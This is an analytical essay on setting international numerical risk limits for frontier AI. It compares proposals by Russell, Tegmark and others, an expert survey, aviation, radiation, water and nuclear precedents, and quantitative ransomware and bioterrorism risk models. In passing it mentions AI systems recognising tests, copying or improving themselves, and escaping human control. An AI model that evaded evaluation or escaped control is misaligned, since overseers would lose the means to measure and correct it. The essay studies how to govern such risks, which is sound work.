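The researchers want regulators to decide how much harm society will accept, after consulting companies, academics and affected communities. Developers would then have to show that their models stay within the limits. The researchers oppose leaving the choice to companies partly because infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. This difference also complicates any global limit, and a single threshold in dollars would not account for it.

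The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, addressed its advice to governments before the Paris summit of February 2025. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* urged them to:

1. agree that the world needs standard risk thresholds for advanced AI;
2. adopt interim thresholds and keep improving them;
3. agree on common definitions;
4. create national regulators to apply the international standards by the end of 2025.

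The interim thresholds would cover a model's ability to help make biological agents, copy itself, or alter and improve its own code. Experts would turn these thresholds, which are stated in words, into numbers where they could. CFG would combine them with a compute threshold. It pointed to two existing figures, 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in an American executive order (since rescinded), but did not choose between them.

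CFG defends acting early by comparing AI to radiology and food safety, where regulators have also relied on expert consensus when data were scarce. This is a fair reason to start with rough thresholds, though the comparison is weaker because AI experts agree less than radiologists do. CFG also saw a benefit for companies, since a country could admit a model without repeating the checks if another country with adequate laws had already judged it low-risk.

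### Russell's and Tegmark's numbers

Russell has reached his figure in two ways. One, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), starts with nuclear power. He argues that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be 10 to 100 times lower, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

Both steps are open to dispute. The American nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is a thousand times looser than Russell's starting point, and the same reasoning applied to it would allow an extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. But extinction would kill some 8 billion people, far more than 100 times the toll of any meltdown, so one could also argue for a much stricter limit than his.

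Russell also compares AI with natural hazards. On 2 December 2025, in testimony for Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman, he said that AI should be no more dangerous than "the background risk that we face from asteroids and so on". He said humanity would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. This fits the rate of impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, which happen roughly once in 100 million years. But people have had little choice about living with asteroids, whereas they choose to build AI. They may therefore demand more safety from AI, or accept less because of its benefits.

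For any one person, a 1 in 100 million chance of death per year is a hundredth of the risk that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. Russell's figure is stricter because everyone would die at once.

Russell concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The ratio depends on the period over which the risk is spread. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, though the quoted remark doesn't include a date. Spread evenly over 50 years, that is about 0.6% a year, or nearly 600,000 times Russell's ceiling. Over ten years, it is about 2.8% a year, or nearly 3 million times the ceiling. Catastrophic harm also includes disasters short of extinction, so these ratios are too high if such disasters make up much of Amodei's 25%. But even if extinction made up only a hundredth of it, the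 risk would be thousands of times the ceiling.

Russell also testified that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on extinction risk, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. If he is right, no developer could show that it met his ceiling, so for now the ceiling would work much like the outright prohibition that some campaigners want.

The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Unlike Russell's proposal, this is a quantity for companies to estimate rather than a maximum that they must respect.

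The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, who had to consider whether the first test might start a runaway fusion reaction. In 1959 he told the writer Pearl Buck that he had approved the test after calculating the odds. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives them as "slightly less" than one in three million. Buck's article is usually quoted as giving three in one million, nine times as high. Both figures are for a single test, so neither can be compared directly with Russell's annual ceiling.

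Tegmark estimates that a highly advanced AI, of a kind that does not yet exist, is 90% likely to threaten humanity, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He wants several companies to calculate the probability by a shared method, because he thinks agreement among them would create political pressure for safety measures. That is plausible if their results are near his, but agreement on a figure as low as Compton's would help the companies justify going ahead.

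### Whom experts would trust to set a limit

The best evidence on what specialists think comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited 379 people, mostly members of the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), although only 116 finished. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

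Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). They also wanted thresholds that governments can enforce (1.46) and that are the same across countries (1.14).

| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
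| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

None of these options was a negotiation between states. The survey included intergovernmental organisations only as a source of advice, which respondents welcomed (1.19). The results therefore show opposition to companies deciding alone, but not support for a treaty. Respondents might also object to a limit that diplomats set without involving companies or civil society.

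The experts supported red lines (1.01), capability thresholds (1.13) and probability ceilings (1.07) about equally, but for different purposes. They thought a developer should pause if its system crosses a red line (1.27). They wanted probability ceilings to inform release decisions (1.22) but were neutral on whether exceeding a ceiling should automatically rule out release (0.00), mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable. They also rejected a single ceiling for all unacceptable risks (−0.67) and preferred different ceilings for different harms (1.22). A treaty that set a single binding probability ceiling would therefore go well beyond what these experts endorsed.

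Respondents disagreed most sharply over whether to define some thresholds by the computation used in training. Respondents from companies also tended to reject using compute thresholds to identify systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while others supported it (0.79). Schuett and colleagues found that company respondents were neutral on deriving capability thresholds from probability ceilings (−0.08), while the rest were mildly in favour (0.70). Koessler and colleagues recommend this approach, which companies would have to carry out.

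The survey behind these scores had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea at all, which may have made thresholds seem more popular than they are. About two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, so the results are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. The survey also predates the breaches of 2026.

### How the proposals compare

Russell proposes a maximum probability of catastrophe but names no institution to enforce it, while the groups that describe who would run the system propose no maximum.

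| Proposal | Form | Number | Who must comply | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Five red lines | No risk figure | Developers, and states that want market access | States, with national authorities judging developers' evidence |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Red lines still to be chosen | None | All providers of advanced AI | Governments, after talks between scientists and diplomats |
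| *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* | Mostly capability thresholds | 25 points for weapons; 60% for recognising tests | Developers | Regulators, after wide consultation |
| CFG | Interim capability and compute thresholds | 10^25 and 10^26 operations as reference points | Developers, under national regulators | States at the AI summits, with expert advice |
| Russell | Probability ceiling | 1 in 100 million a year for extinction | AI developers | Not specified |
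| Tegmark | A probability to estimate, with no ceiling | 90% as his own estimate | Companies building superintelligence | Companies, by a shared method |

The two sets of risk figures also differ greatly in strictness. Suppose there are five serious attempts at a biological attack each year, a model adds 24 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success, and one success in a million leads to extinction. The model would pass the Berkeley test for weapons, but it would add 5 × 0.24 × 0.000001, or 1.2 in a million, to the yearly risk of extinction, which is 120 times Russell's ceiling.

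## How aviation, radiation protection and drinking water got international numbers

States already follow international risk figures for air travel, radiation and drinking water, but they seldom write the probability into law. Regulators turn it into something an inspector can measure, such as the distance between two aircraft, and governments keep some freedom to depart from it.

| Field | Risk figure | What inspectors measure | Who issued it | Freedom left to states |
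|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours in each dimension | Distance between aircraft | International Civil Aviation Organization | They may depart from its standards if they give notice |
| Radiation | About 5 deaths per 100,000 people a year, implied by the dose limit | Dose, up to 1 millisievert a year for the public | International Commission on Radiological Protection | They choose whether to put the limit into law |
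| Drinking water | 1 extra cancer per 100,000 people over 70 years | Concentration of each chemical | World Health Organization | They may pick a figure ten times higher or lower, or set their own limits |

### Aircraft separation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has a target level of safety for deciding how far apart aircraft must fly. The target is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours, in each of three dimensions (sideways, lengthways and vertical). A route that only just met the target in all three would have one fatal accident from a collision in about 67 million flight hours. The stricter American figure of 1 in a billion concerns failures of the aircraft, not collisions.

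Analysts check this target by estimating the risk from traffic data, because crashes are too rare for a count to show whether a region meets it. A region with a million flight hours a year that exactly met the target in one dimension would have such an accident once in 200 years on average. The Airports Authority of India's *BOBASMA Horizontal Safety Monitoring Report* describes one such risk assessment, carried out with the Indian Statistical Institute to confirm that routes over the Indian Ocean region met the target. Parallel routes there are at least 50 nautical miles (93 km) apart.

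An invented example shows how the target leads to a distance. Suppose an aircraft strays 50 nautical miles sideways once in 10 million flight hours, and that the chance of it then hitting another aircraft is 1 in 1,000. The risk is

10⁻⁷ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁰

per flight hour, well within the target. If planners halved the distance and aircraft strayed that far 100 times as often, the risk would be 10⁻⁸, twice the target, and they would have to keep the routes further apart. Pilots and controllers never need to see the probability. They follow the distance.

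Europe has a separate target of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes. In *A different Historical Question*, Spriggs (2017) recalls how it was set. Someone selected past accidents, such as those of Western-built commercial aircraft in controlled airspace, and calculated a rate per flight. Someone else applied an improvement factor, cut the result to two decimal places and declared a target of 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. Dividing by an assumed flight of 90 minutes gives 1.54 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which became 1.55. This is one engineer's memory on a mailing list, but the arithmetic fits. If he is right, the last digit is not meaningful, and the figure combined accident data with a policy choice about how much safer flying should become.

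Such a number can still be useful. *Quantitative Safety Levels* cites an argument by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that figures stop states and companies from attaching different frequencies to the same category of risk. Figures still leave some ambiguity, because engineers have found it surprisingly hard to define when air traffic management directly causes an accident. AI negotiators would have similar trouble defining harm from AI.

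The ICAO target has less legal force than its wide use suggests. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, contains no risk figure. ICAO's Council adopts safety standards in annexes to the treaty. Article 38 lets a state depart from these standards if it finds it "impracticable" to comply or "deems it necessary" to have different rules (*Chicago Conference*, 2013). The state must notify ICAO immediately but does not need permission.

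States have more freedom under ICAO's less binding texts. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* explains that Article 38 doesn't require states to report departures from recommended practices. According to ICAO, the same is true of its procedures, although states must publish significant differences from these for the benefit of operators. From November 2003, Annex 11, on air traffic services, required each state to set an acceptable level of safety, which ICAO had previously only recommended. The level had to be based on regional agreements where these applied. But the annex text allowed a state to express the level in words or in numbers, so a state could comply without adopting 5 × 10⁻⁹ as its national standard.

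When a state departs from a standard, ICAO tells all other members. If the state's rules fall below the standard, other members need not recognise its certificates and licences, as the training company Sassofia (2026) notes. An airline whose certificates other countries reject can't do much international business. The Beijing scientists' plan to make market access depend on an audit would put similar pressure on states.

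The Chicago Convention also leaves out military, customs and police aircraft. When states write rules for these aircraft, they need only have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft. An AI agreement with the same exception would not cover military systems, which may be among the most dangerous.

### Radiation

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, recommends that members of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert (mSv) a year from regulated sources. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for how much harm each kind of radiation does to the body. The limit excludes natural background radiation and a patient's own medical treatment.

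ICRP set its limits by judging what dose people could tolerate. According to the Health Physics Society, an American professional body, it settled on about 1 sievert over a lifetime for workers, or 20 mSv a year over 50 working years. It also set a maximum of 50 mSv in any single year. For the public, ICRP examined the harm from exposure between birth and age 75 and concluded that doses above 1 mSv a year would justify protective action.

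At ICRP's approximate risk of 5% per sievert, a worker who received the full lifetime dose would have a 1 in 20 chance of dying of cancer as a result. That is a high risk to call tolerable, but ICRP wants doses kept well below the limits. Its second principle, quoted in ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*, is to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", taking economic and social factors into account. A plant that exposes its neighbours to 0.9 mSv a year complies with the dose limit but may still be breaking this principle.

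The commission has no power over any government, so its influence depends on its reputation. When it published its limits in 1991, its members came from both sides of the Cold War. ICRP (1991) lists an Argentine chairman and members from Moscow, Taiyuan in China, Łódź, Hiroshima and several American cities. They served as specialists and did not negotiate for their countries. This may have made the limits easier for rival governments to accept, since no government had to concede them to another.

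The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then put the limits into its safety standards, which bind its own operations and the projects it assists but are voluntary for other users. In a 2005 draft, ICRP reported that its limits had entered international standards and the law of nearly all countries. A European Union directive made the 1 mSv limit binding on member states. The United States adopted the same figure for the public but kept a limit of 50 mSv every year for workers, without the lower average that ICRP recommends. ICRP (2007) revised the system and put more weight on reducing doses below the limits, but left the public limit at 1 mSv.

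### Drinking water

The World Health Organization's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (2022) treat chemicals differently depending on whether a safe dose is thought to exist. Some chemicals cause cancer by damaging DNA and in theory carry some risk at any dose. For these, the guidelines recommend limiting the concentration to a level at which drinking the water for 70 years would cause at most one extra cancer per 100,000 people.

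Toxicologists usually get this concentration from experiments on animals given very high doses. They use a mathematical model to estimate the risk at the small doses people drink, then take the upper end of the estimate. The true risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 100,000 and could be close to zero. WHO accepts that nobody can verify the models by experiment. The models tend to overestimate the risk, partly because they usually leave out the body's defences, such as DNA repair.

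For most other chemicals, WHO looks for the highest dose that causes no detectable harm and normally divides it by 100. A factor of ten allows for differences between animals and people, and another for differences among people. When the total factor reaches 1,000, WHO calls the limit provisional. These factors are a simple way to act on poor data. People who set capability thresholds for AI could use similar margins, although toxicologists have the advantage of starting from a dose that they have seen do no harm.

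WHO also has to divide a total among several sources, as states would with a world ceiling on AI risk. People take in many chemicals through food and air as well as water, so WHO usually allots 20% of the tolerable intake to water. It raised this share from 10%, which it had found too cautious. When several chemicals harm the body in the same way, WHO suggests adding up how much of its own limit each one uses, a method with no agreed equivalent for AI. Two chemicals, each at 60% of its limit, would total 120% and be over the combined limit, although each would be acceptable alone.

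WHO's guidelines are not binding. A state can multiply the guideline concentration by ten if it prefers a risk of 1 in 10,000, or divide it by ten if it prefers 1 in a million. WHO expects national standards to differ "appreciably" from its own because water, diet and budgets vary between countries.

Arsenic shows how far practical difficulties can push a limit from its health target. WHO recommends no more than 10 micrograms per litre. WHO's *Arsenic in Drinking-water* (2011) gives estimates for Americans who drink water at that level:

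| | Bladder cancers per 10,000 people | Lung cancers per 10,000 people | Total compared with WHO's usual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 12 | 18 | 300 times |
| Men | 23 | 14 | 370 times |

WHO warns that these may be overestimates. It kept the 10-microgram limit because small water suppliers find it hard to remove more arsenic, and because laboratories can't reliably measure much less than 1 to 10 micrograms.

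Health Canada's *Draft Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality, Arsenic* (2025) finds an even larger gap. It estimates that drinking water with 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre, the existing limit, would cause 7 extra lung cancers per 1,000 people over a lifetime. To reduce that risk to 1 in 100,000, suppliers would have to cut arsenic to 0.014 micrograms, about a 700th of the limit. The draft proposes 5 micrograms, which would halve the risk but leave it about 350 times higher than that target. Health Canada did not propose a lower limit because the available treatment technology could not reliably meet one. Australia had the same 10-microgram limit as Canada, although the two governments disagreed about how dangerous that concentration was. Australia set its limit there because nobody had demonstrated elevated cancer risks at about that level.

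Even the 10-microgram limit is too strict for many places to meet. WHO's *Arsenic* (2022) estimates that 140 million people in at least 70 countries have been drinking water above it, and allows governments to set higher or interim limits while they improve supplies. WHO reduced the limit from 50 micrograms to 10 in 1993 and still called the new figure provisional almost 30 years later. Many developing countries kept the limit of 50 after the change, while Dutch water companies aim for less than 1.

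### The figures on one scale

Radiation and water limits look incomparable until both are expressed as a yearly risk. For radiation, at 5% per sievert, the public limit corresponds to

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000 for each year of exposure. For water, one extra cancer per 100,000 people over 70 years is

0.00001 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.00000014,

or about 1 in 7 million a year. The radiation figure is 350 times higher.

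The radiation and drinking-water figures have different purposes, so the 350-fold gap between them does not mean that regulators value a life less when radiation threatens it. The radiation limit is the most that the law allows, and operators have to aim lower. The water figure is a health target, from which WHO works out a limit if suppliers can achieve that limit. Under the British nuclear scheme, an operator must keep reducing a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, while a risk of 1 in 7 million is low enough to be broadly acceptable.

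The two figures also measure different things. The radiation limit covers all regulated sources together, and the calculation behind it is based on deaths. The water target applies to one chemical at a time, includes both fatal and non-fatal cancers, and uses the upper end of the estimated risk.

The 350-fold gap almost disappears if we compare one limit with another. A person who received 1 mSv every year for 70 years would have about a 3.5 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer from it. Health Canada's estimate for its proposed arsenic limit is also 3.5 in 1,000, though for lung cancer cases rather than cancer deaths. Anyone who cites the 1 in 100,000 water target as a precedent for a legal ceiling on AI risk should therefore also cite the arsenic limit and its much higher estimated risk.

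None of these figures was meant for a global catastrophe. If all 8 billion people received 1 mSv from regulated sources in a year, the same calculation would predict 400,000 deaths, spread over decades. A 1 in 20,000 chance of human extinction has the same expected number of deaths, but either nobody dies or everybody does. A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between these cases, and most people would want a treaty to do so.

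### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors, which also have numerical safety targets, are a closer match for frontier AI because a severe accident is rare, very damaging and able to affect other countries. In 1999 a group of advisers to the IAEA proposed that severe damage to a reactor's core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation at existing plants and less than once in 100,000 years at new ones. Several countries use similar figures.

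The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which states adopted in 1994, contains no such figure. It requires them to regulate their plants, report on safety and discuss one another's reports at regular meetings. After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required designers to aim to prevent long-term contamination outside a plant. States did not adopt it, even though it contained no probability. In 2015 they instead adopted a non-binding declaration that restated the aim.

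A plausible reason for leaving out a binding number is that it might have given other governments grounds to demand that a country close one of its plants. A ceiling on AI risk could expose the United States or China to similar demands about one of its leading companies. The reactor case should worry supporters of a negotiated ceiling more than any other precedent, because it suggests that states can share technical targets for a catastrophic risk while refusing to be legally bound by them.

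### Agreement without certainty

States adopted the radiation limit while the harm from small doses was still uncertain. ICRP assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, and it kept this assumption for doses below 100 mSv when it revised its advice, according to a UK government document. Critics argue that small doses do less harm than this implies, or none. In May 2025 a US executive order directed the country's nuclear regulator to reconsider its reliance on the assumption.

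No realistic study could settle the question at 1 mSv. Suppose one in five people would die of cancer anyway and the dose adds a risk of 1 in 20,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about a billion people who had received the dose and a billion who had not.

This is a good reason to doubt that states can't agree on a limit until scientists can prove the probabilities. WHO's use of cancer models that can't be tested is another. But the uncertainty about radiation is narrower than the uncertainty about AI. Scientists have measured the effects of high doses, notably among survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, and disagree about how to extrapolate to low doses. The linear model predicts a 1 in 200 chance of fatal cancer at 100 mSv, and the main dispute is whether 1 mSv carries about a hundredth of that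 risk or much less.

AI has no comparable set of past catastrophes from which to draw such a line. Using the most cautious plausible assumption would also be harder for AI than for radiation. If ICRP is too cautious, the world spends too much on shielding, but a treaty based on the highest plausible estimate of AI risk might forbid every frontier model, and governments that expect large benefits from AI would be unlikely to sign it.

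### What frontier AI lacks

Data and a good unit of measurement both helped in all three fields. A millisievert means the same in every country, and doses from two sources can be added together. ICRP's risk per sievert converts the total into a rough probability of harm. A capability test gives a score, but nobody knows how much risk each extra point adds, and one model's score can't be added to another's. Without such a conversion, states can't turn a tolerable level of AI risk into a limit on test scores, as air traffic planners turn a tolerable collision risk into a minimum distance between aircraft.

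Finding a trusted technical body may be easier. ICRP was founded in 1928 and had been advising governments for more than 60 years when it recommended the 1 mSv limit in its present form. The UN's scientific panel on AI has had far less time to build a reputation, and companies own much of the evidence it would need. But specialists from rival countries have worked together on such questions before, and the Beijing red lines are a modest sign that AI scientists can too.

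States could easily copy the national discretion in these schemes, and a right to opt out would make an AI agreement easier to sign, but it would be more dangerous than in aviation or drinking water. A government that tolerates 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre of drinking water mainly endangers its own people, and other countries can turn away an airline whose certificates they don't trust. They have no similar way to keep out a pathogen that someone made with an AI system from a state that had opted out.

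## Estimating catastrophe risk by a method states could share

Frontier AI lacks a way to convert test scores into risk, which a risk model would have to provide. The most detailed such model published in 2025 covers ordinary cybercrime and comes with advice not to base decisions on its exact figures.

### How an estimate is built

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a separate risk model for each scenario, such as a gang using AI to break into a company and hold its files to ransom. The method is meant to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but most testing so far has been on cyberattacks.

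The modellers then split the scenario into factors that they can estimate one at a time. When people misuse AI, the usual formula is

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

Modellers estimate each factor from records of past attacks and tests of what AI systems can do. Where neither is enough, they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists.

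Each factor is uncertain, so the method uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range that an expert finds plausible, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The resulting spread of answers shows how wrong an estimate might be, which multiplying the best guesses would hide.

A probability ceiling limits the chance of a catastrophe, which states cannot work out from expected harm alone. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from a thousand attacks that cost $1 million each, or from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Only the disaster would be a catastrophe, so states would also need to know how much of the expected harm comes from large events.

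### A risk model of ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They published their working for one of them, in which skilled gangs of about ten people break into small companies, copy their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. Without AI, they estimated:

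| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | – | about 10% | – |

Nobody has counted these gangs, so the figure of ten rests on assumptions. The researchers start with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its makers and assume that 200 have the right size and skill. They then assume that 40% of those 200 attack companies of this size, that 40% of the gangs attacking such companies both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs doing both get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine, which they round to ten. Other plausible shares give 1 or 40.

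The researchers estimated that the gang would make 150 attempts a year based on its working hours, 350 based on its past successes, and 400 based on the income it would need to keep its members motivated. They compromised on 200 because they trusted the estimate based on working hours more.

The most likely values give 10 × 200 × 0.1, or 200 successful attacks a year. If 30% of victims pay an average of $100,000, as the researchers assume, ransoms would come to $6 million a year, not counting other damage. The low values would give about 8 successful attacks and the high values 2,000, although the two inputs are unlikely to both be at the same extreme.

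The 10% chance of success is the chance that the gang completes all 11 steps of an attack, such as entering the network, finding valuable files and copying them out. Two of the steps almost always succeed. If the other nine were equally hard, each would succeed about 77% of the time, because 0.77^9 is roughly 0.1. An AI system that raised each of those chances to 85% would increase the overall chance to 23%, so modest help at each of the nine steps can more than double the number of successful attacks.

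To estimate how much AI helps, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each factor, the specialists imagined AI systems at five levels of ability, each defined by the hardest task it could complete on a standard test. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. After discussing their reasons online, they estimated everything again.

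Even a careful procedure produced some odd answers. One specialist gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently having ignored that estimate, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities.

Because this process can take weeks or months, the researchers used it for only one scenario, which involved ransomware. To cover more scenarios, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase calculated from the simulated ones.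 The results for the other eight scenarios, which rely on simulated experts, may therefore be too low.

With the AI available in late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall occurred because their estimates with AI had narrower ranges than those without it, which removed some rare, very high values and lowered the average. A government that took the result at face value would conclude that AI protects large companies from ransomware.

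The estimate also became outdated quickly. It was based on the best models completing 55% of the tasks on Cybench, and models now complete about 93%. States would need to redo the estimate at least once a year, and probably whenever a much stronger model appeared.

Murray and colleagues argue that such uncertain numbers are worth publishing because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. This is also the best reason for states to share a risk model. If American and Chinese officials reached different totals, they could find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers, how much AI helps them or how much damage they would do, and perhaps commission a study of that factor.

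### From crime to catastrophe

Ransomware gangs attack thousands of companies a year, which provides data for estimating the risk, but nobody has yet used AI to cause a pandemic. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to make up for the missing data with a simple model based on historical cases, expert elicitation and the frequency of comparable events. It works through a case in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates with a dangerous skill by 10 percentage points. Researchers can test for such a rise with volunteers, but they can't test how many of the newly capable people would attempt an attack, which affects the result just as much.

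There are no past cases of loss of control, and no accepted list of the steps it would involve. Jackson and colleagues point out that modellers of cyberattacks can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but that no equivalent exists for loss of control or for biological, chemical and nuclear attacks.

A gap in the list of scenarios matters more when checking a ceiling than in most other uses of a risk model. Suppose that modellers study nine scenarios, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe a year. The total is 9 in 100,000, just under a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. If they have overlooked two more scenarios of the same size, the true total is 11 in 100,000, which is over the ceiling. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods may miss scenarios and so give only a lower bound on the risk, which can show that a system exceeds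 a ceiling but not that it complies.

Most risk models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although each side adapts to the other. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes a network of linked factors that includes defences, but in its standard form such a network cannot contain loops, so it cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. Adding detail does not always help, because where data are poor, each extra factor is another guess and the result can look more accurate than it is. Several workshop participants would have accepted an estimate that was only of the right order of magnitude.

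The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is similarly cautious about the evidence used in these models. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's pre-release test results do not reliably predict its risks in real use.

### Added risk and its baseline

If states limit only the marginal risk, the risk that AI adds, they have to estimate what would have happened without it. Their choice of baseline can decide whether a model complies. In this invented example, the limit on added risk is 2 in 10,000 a year:

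| Situation | Yearly chance of an engineered pandemic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2 in 10,000 |
| AI models already in use | 5 in 10,000 |
| The same, plus a new model | 6 in 10,000 |

The new model adds 1 in 10,000 to the present risk, which is within the limit. Compared with a world without AI, the models together add 4 in 10,000, which is twice the limit.

A world without AI is the better baseline for a joint limit, but evidence about it is becoming scarcer. Murray and colleagues relied on crime figures from the previous two or three years, when attackers made little use of AI. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks made without AI to become harder to obtain as criminals build AI into their work undetected. Databases of software flaws seldom record whether AI helped someone exploit a flaw.

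Researchers could then measure AI's contribution only by recruiting volunteers, giving some of them access to AI and comparing the two groups' results. This is especially hard in biology. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that biological data are uncertain, that results vary with place and environment, and that laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that is hard to write down.

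States could instead freeze the baseline at a particular year, as climate negotiators do when they measure warming from pre-industrial times. They might choose 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. But laboratory equipment gets cheaper and police get better at catching gangs whether or not AI improves. States that compared risk in 2035 with risk in 2022 would attribute the effects of these changes to AI. A technical panel could correct the baseline for them, though this would give the panel considerable power over the result. Loss of control does not raise this problem, since that risk is zero without AI.

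### What states would have to standardize

Two honest teams can get very different risk estimates because they count different things. While looking for data on ransomware, Murray and colleagues found a claim of 493 million attempts in 2022. That would be about 160,000 attempts for each of the roughly 3,000 people they thought were involved. The source had probably counted every malicious email or automated scan. To share a method, states would need to agree on what counts as an attempt before they estimated any probabilities.

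A shared method would also need a common list of scenarios and a procedure for adding to it. Otherwise, each government could leave out the scenarios in which its own companies look dangerous.

Severity scales differ too. California's law on frontier AI sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while one company's framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies express risk as a probability, a position on a grid or a word such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore both report a "moderate" risk when their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. States would have to agree on bands of deaths and damage, and require companies to give a probability for each band.

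Rules for expert elicitation would be the most contentious part, because the choice of experts and the way of combining their answers can both determine the result. Suppose three national teams put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 50,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500, and the ceiling is 1 in 5,000:

| Rule for combining the estimates | Combined estimate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | Met |
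| Geometric mean | about 1 in 6,300 | Met |
| Ordinary mean | about 1 in 1,400 | Broken |
| Highest estimate | 1 in 500 | Broken |

Each of these rules has respectable defenders. Murray and colleagues' simulation sampled every expert equally often, which amounts to using the ordinary mean and lets one very worried expert outweigh several calm ones. States should choose the rule before they see any estimates, because afterwards they will know which rule favours which state.

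States would also have to decide who counts as an expert. Few people understand both AI and a field such as virology. Some of Jackson and colleagues' participants suggested using superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, but others doubted that a generalist could judge how much an AI system helps with one technical step of an attack. Experts simulated by an AI model would be cheap and could repeat the estimates for every new model. However, an AI system would then be helping to estimate the danger of systems like itself, and a rival state would have good reason to distrust a panel simulated by an American company's model.

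According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, developers also differ in how much access they give outside evaluators, often set the scope of the tests themselves and need not act on the findings. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that testers who see only a system's answers miss risks. They may need access to the system's training data or internal workings, which developers fear could leak. One proposal is a secure computing environment where testers can examine a model but not copy it. It would also have to hide the testers' methods from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass.

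National AI safety institutes have begun to develop common tests. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1, covering general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Small differences in how testers set up the model changed the results. In 2025 another exercise, mainly about methods, tried out common tests for AI agents, including tests of cyber skills. This work is useful because states need scores that are comparable across countries before they can use them in a shared risk model. But the exercises did not estimate the probability of harm, and China was not a founding member of the institutes' network.

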